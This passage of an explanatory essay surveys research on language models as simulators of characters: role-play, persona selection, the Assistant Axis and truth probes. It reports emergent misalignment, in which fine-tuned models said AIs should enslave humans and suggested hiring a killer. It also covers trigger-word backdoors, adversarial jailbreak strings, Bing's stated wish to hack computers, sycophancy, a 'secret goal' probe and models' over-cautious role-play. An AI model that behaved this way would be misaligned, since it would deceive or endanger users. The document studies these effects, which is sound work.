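Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus gave this picture the terms most people now use. The network that predicts text is a *simulator*, and a character or process that appears in the text it generates is a *simulacrum*.

Earlier writers on AI safety expected advanced systems to be agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander explains on the blog Astral Codex Ten that GPT-3 didn't fit any of these categories. He retells janus's story of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. An oracle would have tried to answer correctly the first time. GPT-3 was continuing the text it was given, and the second prompt made a clever answer likely.

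janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that physics has not mastered the course, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of her pen. Another student passes under the same laws. A wrong answer from a language model likewise shows what one simulacrum is like, and a different prompt may produce a simulacrum that gets it right.

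On this account, the question of whether a model believes that the Earth moves is incomplete without a specified character. But not all of the model's knowledge depends on the character in this way. Unlike the laws of physics, which don't contain the answers to the exam, a network has to store most of the facts that its best-informed characters state. So the simulator can store a large amount of fairly accurate information without having a settled stance.

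### A game of twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing roles, so that everyday words such as "believes" can be applied to them without implying that they have human minds. It compares a base model to an actor in improvised theatre, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on, rather than an actor in a scripted play, who knows the character from the start. At any point many characters are compatible with the conversation, and the paper describes them as being in "superposition", a term borrowed from physics. In the formula, this superposition is the set of weights on z.

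The best illustration from Shanahan and colleagues is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They say that a chatbot asked to think of an object only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, and that it has not chosen an object, although the user will probably assume it has.

Suppose the chatbot has said that the object is alive, is an animal and is smaller than a cat. A mouse, a frog and a wasp all fit these answers. The player gives up, and the chatbot names a mouse. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a frog instead. If it had settled on the mouse at the start, it would have named the mouse again.

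The test can rule out an advance choice but can't confirm one. A chatbot that names a mouse every time may have chosen it in advance, or a mouse may simply be by far the most probable object given the answers. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a developer can easily fix the problem by having the chatbot write down an object in text that the player can't see. Many current systems produce hidden reasoning before they reply, so they can do this. The game shows what happens when a chatbot can record a choice only in the visible conversation.

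The object in the game corresponds to the speaker in a conversation. When asked for an opinion, a base model produces one that suits the characters consistent with the conversation so far, and on another run it may produce the opposite. Shanahan and colleagues infer that a base model has no "true authentic voice". A user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats has therefore brought out another character, not the real self behind the polite one.

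Regenerating replies can also help distinguish between kinds of false statement. Details that a chatbot makes up will vary widely from one run to the next, but a chatbot that plays an honest character and has outdated information will repeat the same falsehood. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might consistently name France as champions.

Deception is harder to detect, because a deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to each about the fact that customer doesn't know, so an investigator could expose the deception by playing both customers and comparing the answers.

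Unlike Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters. Because their account is a way of describing behaviour, results from probes and interventions can hardly count against it, though they can count against Andreas's. They also limit their account to base models and say it is unclear whether it holds after further training. Alexander goes further and regards the Assistant as another character played by the same simulator.

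A description of the speaker still leaves a wide range of possible speakers because, as Kang and colleagues note, a few demographic traits fit a vast number of people. If a prompt describes a middle-aged nurse from Leeds, the model may give her three children in one run and none in the next. Neither is an error, since both versions fit the description. To keep her the same across runs, the user has to add each new detail to the prompt or start with a long life story.

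### Is "simulation" the right word?

The word "simulator" drew objections almost as soon as it became popular, mostly from people who accepted much of the underlying picture. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, an essay from February 2023, argues that a forecast does not correspond to any single simulated person. Its example is a prompt in which somebody sees John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One GPT-3-era model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but the prompt contained almost no evidence of which staff member wrote it or when, so the model's forecast had to cover all of the staff.

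Readers replied that they had always understood a simulation as a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the text continues. Shanahan uses "superposition" for the same idea. The essay's author agreed that janus had meant this but thought it wasn't what "simulation" usually means, so on this point the two sides disagree mainly about terminology.

The essay's other, more substantial argument is that a model can predict real text very well and still generate nonsense. Suppose a good model is modified to give 1% probability at every step to a special token that appears nowhere in the corpus. This raises the loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But over 1,000 generated tokens, the chance that the special token appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. After that the model could produce anything, because its predictions following a token that isn't in the corpus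 don't affect the loss.

A second example needs no increase in loss. Imagine a corpus in which the first 30 tokens of each document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, meaning a code computed from them. It is easy to check whether a hash matches a text but practically impossible to find a text that matches a given hash, so a model that generates the opening itself will nearly always produce a mismatch. The model could then tell from the mismatch that the document isn't from the corpus and behave arbitrarily from there on without any penalty.

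The essay notes that neither case can arise for a perfect predictor, whose generated text has exactly the same distribution as the corpus, but every real model is imperfect. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything as perverse as the special token, and the examples are only meant to prove that low loss doesn't rule out such behavior. The models that deteriorate after their own arithmetic errors are a milder and better-documented case of the same gap between predicting and generating.

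*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, also from February 2023, starts from an experiment in which its author asked ChatGPT to review nonexistent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their truthfulness. A truthful character, such as Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, ought to admit that he has never heard of the film, but ChatGPT produced confident reviews. The essay's explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely write about it online, so online discussions of films consist almost entirely of opinions from people who have.

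Commenters defended the simulator account by suggesting that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. A request for a review more or less implies such a world, and a human writer given the same task would also invent a plot. The defence is fair for this example, but if the imagined world can always change to fit the output, the account no longer predicts anything. The hidden-speaker formula does better if z includes the speaker's situation as well as character. Someone writing a review has probably seen the film, and that remains the best prediction even when the film doesn't exist.

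Beth Barnes warns in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* that the word "simulation" may suggest that the network computes the real process the text describes. She had met people who thought a perfect predictor could replace hacking, because a user could prompt it to act as a terminal on somebody else's computer and read the files. But the network was trained on text, and the text that follows such a prompt in a corpus is probably a session that somebody made up as an illustration. Similarly, if a prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the most likely continuation is what a person would write if they invented the results.

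Barnes also describes a model that received only the title of a blog post and then answered questions about what the post said. Barnes distinguishes this from answering with the text in the prompt, because copying a quotation and inventing one require quite different operations inside the network. An observer should be able to tell the two apart, even when the model seems to be simulating somebody who has the post open in both cases.

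In the comments, supporters of the simulator account answered that hardly anyone takes the physics literally. They valued the term for correcting the worse ideas that GPT-3 was a rational agent with a single goal or a mere parrot with no model of the world. Both corrections were useful, but Barnes's warning still applies. The experiments on orbits give it some support, since a network predicted planets' positions accurately but did not apply Newton's law to new tasks. Researchers have to test case by case how closely a network's internal process resembles the real one.

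### Forecasting how groups of people answer

A language model that combines many speakers in the right proportions should be able to reproduce how the members of a population differ. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested this by asking 45 models to predict what share of a group chose each option in 20 existing datasets of human answers. The datasets cover opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests from more than 130 countries.

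The score compares the model's forecast Q with the real answers P and with an even split U:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another to make two distributions equal. If 70% of people say yes, an even split is off by 0.20. A forecast of 62% is off by 0.08 and scores 60. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast worse than an even split scores below zero. (To avoid dividing by zero when people really do split evenly, Hu and colleagues use the average distance for the whole dataset in the denominator.)

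The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Scores were highest on surveys of opinions and attitudes. On tests of manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training suppresses such answers. If so, making the characters more agreeable also made the models less accurate about people. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may score considerably higher.

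For eight of the models, the team compared these scores with results on other tests. The correlation was highest, at 0.939, with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. It was 0.86 with a test of graduate-level science, 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots and 0.48 with competition mathematics. A link with knowledge makes sense, because predicting how farmers in Ghana will answer a question about prices requires knowing something about farming in Ghana. But with only eight models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.99 for the correlation with MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for the one with competition mathematics. The ranking is therefore uncertain, and a general difference in quality between the models could explain much of it.

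The team also tested base models and post-trained models differently. For base models, they read the probabilities of the option letters, which tests the mixture of speakers directly. They asked post-trained models to write out percentages, such as 30% for option A. This resembles the forecaster among the Aristotelians, who reports what her neighbours think without sharing their opinion. A high score on this second test shows knowledge about a population, which a model could have without being able to speak as its members do.

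The difference may explain an apparent conflict between studies. The best base model in *SimBench* scored 15.90, well below the leading post-trained models. But Kang and colleagues report that base models are much better at producing what a person would write next in a conversation. They compared each model's average loss on human replies with its average loss on replies it had generated. The two were nearly equal for base models, while post-trained models had far higher loss on human replies than on their own.

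Equality is expected if the model and the people draw from the same distribution, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a model that gave every token the same probability would pass too. The team therefore also compared whole collections of human and generated replies. They found that base models sometimes strayed off topic and lost track of a person's intentions in long conversations. The best results came from having a base model generate several candidate replies and a post-trained model pick among them.

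Hu and colleagues found a related pattern across 13 pairs of models. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at a level equivalent to about a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. When people disagreed more than that, the base models did better. A model that puts most of its probability on one good answer will forecast people's responses well when they agree but badly when they are divided.

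Specific demographic groups were harder still. The team took questions from five large surveys and compared each model's score for the general population with its score for people who shared one attribute. All five models scored lower for these groups, by averages of 1.27 to 4.61 points.

| Attribute that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
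| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These losses must come from the models' errors about either who belongs to a group or what its members think. The vagueness of a label such as "attends services weekly" doesn't explain them, because the task was to forecast the whole group, and a model with the right mixture of speakers would do that well. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions. They tested only one attribute at a time because the surveys had too few respondents to give reliable figures for combinations such as women aged 30 to 49.

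## Whether later training produces a stable self

A base model will continue a conversation as a nurse, a car dealer or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the text it receives. After post-training, the same network answers nearly every user as a polite and helpful AI. The training may have given the network a viewpoint of its own or only made one of its many characters the default.

### One character out of many

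In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistants, favour the idea of a default character. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to produce many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the network writes when it talks to a user. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan, and aim to name it and collect the evidence.

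The account makes a prediction about what a model learns from a training example. Suppose the example pairs a request x with a reply y. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training follows Bayes' rule:

new weight of character z ∝ old weight of z · P(y | x, z)

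This is the hidden-speaker formula again, but here the evidence comes from training examples and its effect outlasts any one conversation.

Suppose the Assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, with the starting weights below. Asked for ordinary code, the careful character leaves a security hole 2% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 90%. The table shows how the weights change as the model trains on replies that contain a hole. (The numbers are invented.)

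| Examples with a security hole | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| One | 68.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Two | 6.8% | 23.3% | 69.9% |
| Three | 0.2% | 10.0% | 89.8% |

A malicious character presumably gives bad medical advice too, so three examples of bad code have changed the model's answers on subjects the examples never mentioned. If the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would have written one about equally often, and their weights would hardly have changed.

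### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like this one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes that nobody had asked for or mentioned. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it stated that AIs should enslave humans and suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband.

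On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's message asked for it. One would expect both results if the model were learning about the character behind the code. However, the team first published the effect in 2025, so the persona selection model explains it after the fact.

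The effect also appeared in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuned base model answered everything with code, so Betley and colleagues had to embed their questions in the code of a web application. In that setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require earlier training as an assistant, which fits the claim that the bad characters come from pretraining.

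Other results suggest that a model's misbehavior can depend on context rather than reflect an overall change of character. Every model trained on insecure code became more misaligned when asked to answer in the form of Python code, including some that had seemed normal when they answered in prose. Betley and colleagues could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger word appeared. This is compatible with Marks and colleagues' view that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the context narrows further, but a character that varies with the answer format is not very stable.

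The strict Bayesian version has another problem. After 6,000 examples, the careful character in the table would have essentially no weight, yet GPT-4o still gave no misaligned answer 80% of the time. Perhaps most of the weight went to characters who do harm only in code, or training may not follow Bayes' rule closely. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

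### Traits inside the network

As a network processes text, its units produce lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to character traits.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy. A program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The vector is the difference between the network's activations in the two cases. Adding the sycophancy vector to the activations of a small open model caused the model to flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector caused it to invent information. The vectors also became active before a reply began, so their activity could be used to predict which trait the reply would show.

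Training on wrong answers to mathematics questions made models more sycophantic, more likely to hallucinate and more "evil". The researchers largely prevented these changes by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during training. They propose that the added vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so training does not build it into the weights. Subtracting the vector after training also reversed the changes, but it made the models less capable.

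Marks and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied the internal features of versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was also active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature increased the misalignment, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. So the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character that the network had already learned. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be skewed, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, and researchers would then find more of them.

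### Answers that no character would give

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does. It then told the user that the equation was incorrect, apologised, and said that it was true after all. People don't usually change their minds twice about a simple sum, so it is hard to name a character who would behave this way.

Marks and colleagues guess that the network represents the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as somebody who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic (perhaps suspecting a trick) and as somebody knowledgeable. They attribute other strange errors to the network's limits rather than to the Assistant's character. Similarly, a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a physicist who thinks so too.

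They explain adversarial strings similarly. These are near-gibberish sequences, found by computer search, that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In their view, the string disrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, somewhat as getting a novelist drunk would affect the novel's characters.

All this may be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character and anything else can count as a poor portrayal of it. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their account, but a reader often couldn't tell such text from a clumsy portrayal. Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure" how complete the account is, and they leave open whether the network could have goals of its own behind the character.

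### The Assistant's place among other roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly post-training fixes the default character. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all much less capable than today's best models. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five instructions for each role. The team averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

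In all three models, the main direction had fantastical or theatrical roles at one end and roles such as evaluator and analyst at the other. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average across the fully played roles, which gives nearly the same direction as the main one.

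Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end changed how the model identified itself. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After the push, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

To test whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When continuing the phrase "My job is to", the models then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and religious callings less often. The team infers that the Assistant came mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and became associated with being an AI only later.

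### Drift

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot talked with the journalist Kevin Roose for two hours. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that the chatbot's behaviour became increasingly bizarre, and that it eventually told Roose it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

Lu and colleagues reproduced milder cases by having other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each kind of topic, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

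Lu and colleagues conclude that the user's latest message affects where a model's next reply falls on the axis more than the model's earlier position does. The content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Stories like Roose's suggest that a model gradually drifts out of character. On this reading, though, long emotional conversations cause drift mostly because the user keeps sending emotional messages, and a question about a spreadsheet might bring the Assistant straight back.

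Replies further from the Assistant end were more often followed by harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), though the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

The team then held the models in place with a method they call activation capping. Let h be the activation at one layer of the network, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ a minimum position along it. The method replaces h with

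h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and moves the activation up to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's usual position and applied the cap at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

On prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, an outside correction could hardly have helped so much if post-training had already fixed the character firmly.

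### When the model plays somebody else

Some of a model's dispositions may persist when it changes roles. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such dispositions in *ANIMASK* by stopping 40 stories partway through and having six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At each consequential choice, they also had the model choose again without the character's personality and goals, given only the character's name, location and factual memories, along with the story so far.

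Another model rated how forcefully the character acted in each version. The five steps on the scale were yielding, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line by means such as violence or deception. The same model also marked the one step, or two adjacent steps, that the character's description supported, without seeing what the character had done.

At about three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already within the range the description supported. It was too cautious for the character at about one choice in six and too forceful at about one in ten. The description changed the step and kept the action within range in only 7% of cases for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% for the other five models.

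The effects of this caution accumulated over a whole story. The human writers had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, whereas only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she has neither accepted nor refused it by the end.

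In interviews during the story, the models still answered accurately as their characters, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. But a high score for traits did not predict that the description would affect the character's choices. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this at every interview. Yet when her description called for force, she backed down, as the model also did when it was not given the description.

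The three-quarters figure probably overstates how much the model contributes by itself. The stripped-down version could still read the earlier scenes, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model without a description at first infers the character from them. The descriptions also called for the same step, pressing on, more than half the time, so a model that usually presses on would often be within range by chance. The shared caution is harder to dismiss, because all six models moved the stories in the same direction. But all six are post-trained, so the experiment can't show which stage of training made them cautious.

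### Weights, character or conversation

Whether a model has a stable self also depends on what "self" refers to. The weights are the most stable candidate, since they stay fixed between training runs and the same weights serve every user. But they can produce a conspiracy theorist character as well as the Assistant.

Post-training seems to affect more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads means a problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability over many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user.

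A second candidate is the character, which developers try to shape and users recognise from one conversation to the next. nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) argues that this character started out badly underspecified. Early developers asked base models to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant before any such assistant existed for the training text to describe. The models filled the gaps partly with what people had written about language models.

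Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence fits this. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Its training as an assistant probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse.

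Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replies that people also speak as characters, and that even someone speaking as "herself" has chosen a character. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a person who is formal at work and silly at home has one body and one memory, whereas two conversations with the Assistant may share no memory.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thing a user talks to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a real mind. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. On this view, a user who opens a new chat talks to a new entity, even though the weights and the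 character are the same.

This suits the game of twenty questions, where the only commitments are the answers already given in that conversation. It also means the self usually lasts no longer than the chat, unless the product carries memories over to the next one. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. But the mechanics matter more for deciding whether we can rely on a speaker's statements.

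Nobody seems to have measured whether the Assistant is becoming more coherent as models improve. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist has the impression that it is becoming less coherent. Marks and colleagues, also going by impression, did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

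### A steady manner and a steady view of the facts

An assistant could courteously tell an astronomer that the Earth orbits the Sun and an Aristotelian that the Sun orbits the Earth. Its manner would be stable, but its account of the solar system would depend on who was asking. A model playing a pirate could drop the Assistant's manner and still get the astronomy right.

Most measurements of the Assistant concern its manner. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to the Assistant include being calm and methodical, but a calm, methodical answer can be false. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed polite while it denied and then affirmed that 3 + 5 = 8. In the capping experiment, keeping the manner steady greatly reduced harmful answers but barely changed scores on knowledge and mathematics, so manner and accuracy are at least partly separable.

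But they are not independent. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The training examples had changed only the vocabulary, but someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models also differed markedly from the control models on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions.

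Honesty may spread from one subject to another in the same way. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could learn to claim that it has none, or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues recommend the second reply because they predict that training on a lie will favour a character who is more willing to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, tests that reward guessing would favour a character who bluffs.

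A test for a stable view of the facts would ask the model the same neutral question in many conversations and roles, and after pressure from the user. The model with the archaic bird names might pass this test by answering "38" every time. Its answers alone would not show whether it had lost the modern figure or still had it and was answering as a speaker from the 1880s would.

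## Whether models hold a record of what is true, and whether playing a character changes it

The model that answers "38" may still have a record of the modern number of US states, but researchers can't tell from its answers alone. They search its activations for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, no matter who is speaking.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe works like the probes that found the Othello board, but it sorts statements into true and false. To train one, a researcher collects statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", and runs each through the language model. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The researcher picks a layer and keeps the list for the end of the statement, since only there can the numbers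 reflect the whole sentence. Call this list h. The simplest probe learns a direction w, which is another list of the same length, and a constant b. Its output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If w·h + b is 2, the output is 0.88, and if it is −2, the output is 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to lower the log loss on the labels "true" and "false" while the language model itself stays fixed. The probe then has to classify statements on a topic it wasn't trained on.

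In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's slightly more complex probe for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. At the last layer, the probes classified between 72% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on which topic had been left out of training.

A probe's good score shows that the activations contain information about truth, but its output may not match what the model itself treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to somebody who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are correct and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

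Training on text alone could lead a network to develop a truth direction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A network that represents whether the preceding statements were true can therefore predict the next one better, much as it can by recognising a reliable source. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), who trained models in artificial settings and traced truth directions to this pattern.

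### Probes that failed on "not"

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find the truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe outputs p⁺ for a statement and p⁻ for its negation, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term makes the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term penalises the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur 0.0001, so the probe learns to produce near-certain outputs however uncertain the model may be. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%, slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers.

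Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to labelled statements, choosing simple and uncontroversial ones. Their probes transferred well from one set of statements to another, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). Marks and Tegmark also pushed the model's activations along the truth direction, which made the model more likely to call a false statement true. This result is stronger than a good classification score because it shows that the direction affects what the model does.

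Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes still work when "not" is added to a statement. At the last layer, probes trained on affirmative statements about other topics correctly classified 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than chance. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53%. Contrast-consistent search also reached only 50% to 57%. It had mostly learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true.

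Later work suggests that the problem depends on the layer and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers link Tripoli with Libya before the network has applied the "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to a model's capability. The 2023 failure may be partly due to LLaMA 30B being weak by current standards. Early processing doesn't explain it, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the late layers.

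### What else a probe could be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection still applies to better models. A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training set, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is already settled. The true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and likely to be in textbooks. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" would therefore do as well on the usual tests as one that had learned "true".

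The coherence requirement that Burns and colleagues used doesn't rule out a probe that tracks popular opinion. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1, so such a probe could satisfy the left-hand term of their formula perfectly.

An apparent record of truth in a text predictor may actually be a record of plausibility. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is both true and a much more likely sentence than the false "Rome is the name of a country". To separate the two, researchers need statements that are plausible but false, such as the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains.

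A probe may also respond to how well a statement fits the text before it. Schouten and colleagues tested this on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters by putting a premise before each claim, such as "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet". The probes' outputs rose after a supporting premise and fell after a contradicting one, as they should. But when the researchers had trained the probes on claims without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved the output about as much as the relevant premise. Including premises in training reduced the problem, but in Llama 2 7B irrelevant text still had roughly 40% to 80% of the effect of relevant text.

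Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's activations towards the "false" end of this direction without changing the premise's words. The outputs for claims that followed from the premise dropped by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use the direction to draw inferences, even though irrelevant text disturbs it.

Models may also have more than one truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, but failed on some lies, including sycophantic (flattering) ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well again, so there was a general direction alongside narrower ones. Post-training had moved sycophantic lies further from the other kinds of statement in the models' representations. A probe trained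 on encyclopedia facts could therefore miss flattery in the assistants most likely to produce it.

A network can also represent a fact and someone's false belief about it at the same time. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that used short stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes accurately recovered both what was true in the story and what the character believed. A model that plays Aristotle might likewise represent both his view of the Earth and the modern one.

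### Readings that flip during a conversation

The strongest evidence against a fixed record comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and read the activations at that word. With no earlier conversation, the activations for true answers lay towards one end of a direction and those for false answers towards the other.

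They then told the model that it was "opposite day", when it should answer every question wrongly, and showed it two examples. The probe's readings reversed, placing false answers at the "factual" end. It had apparently learned to detect which answer fit the context. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to separate true from false in both.

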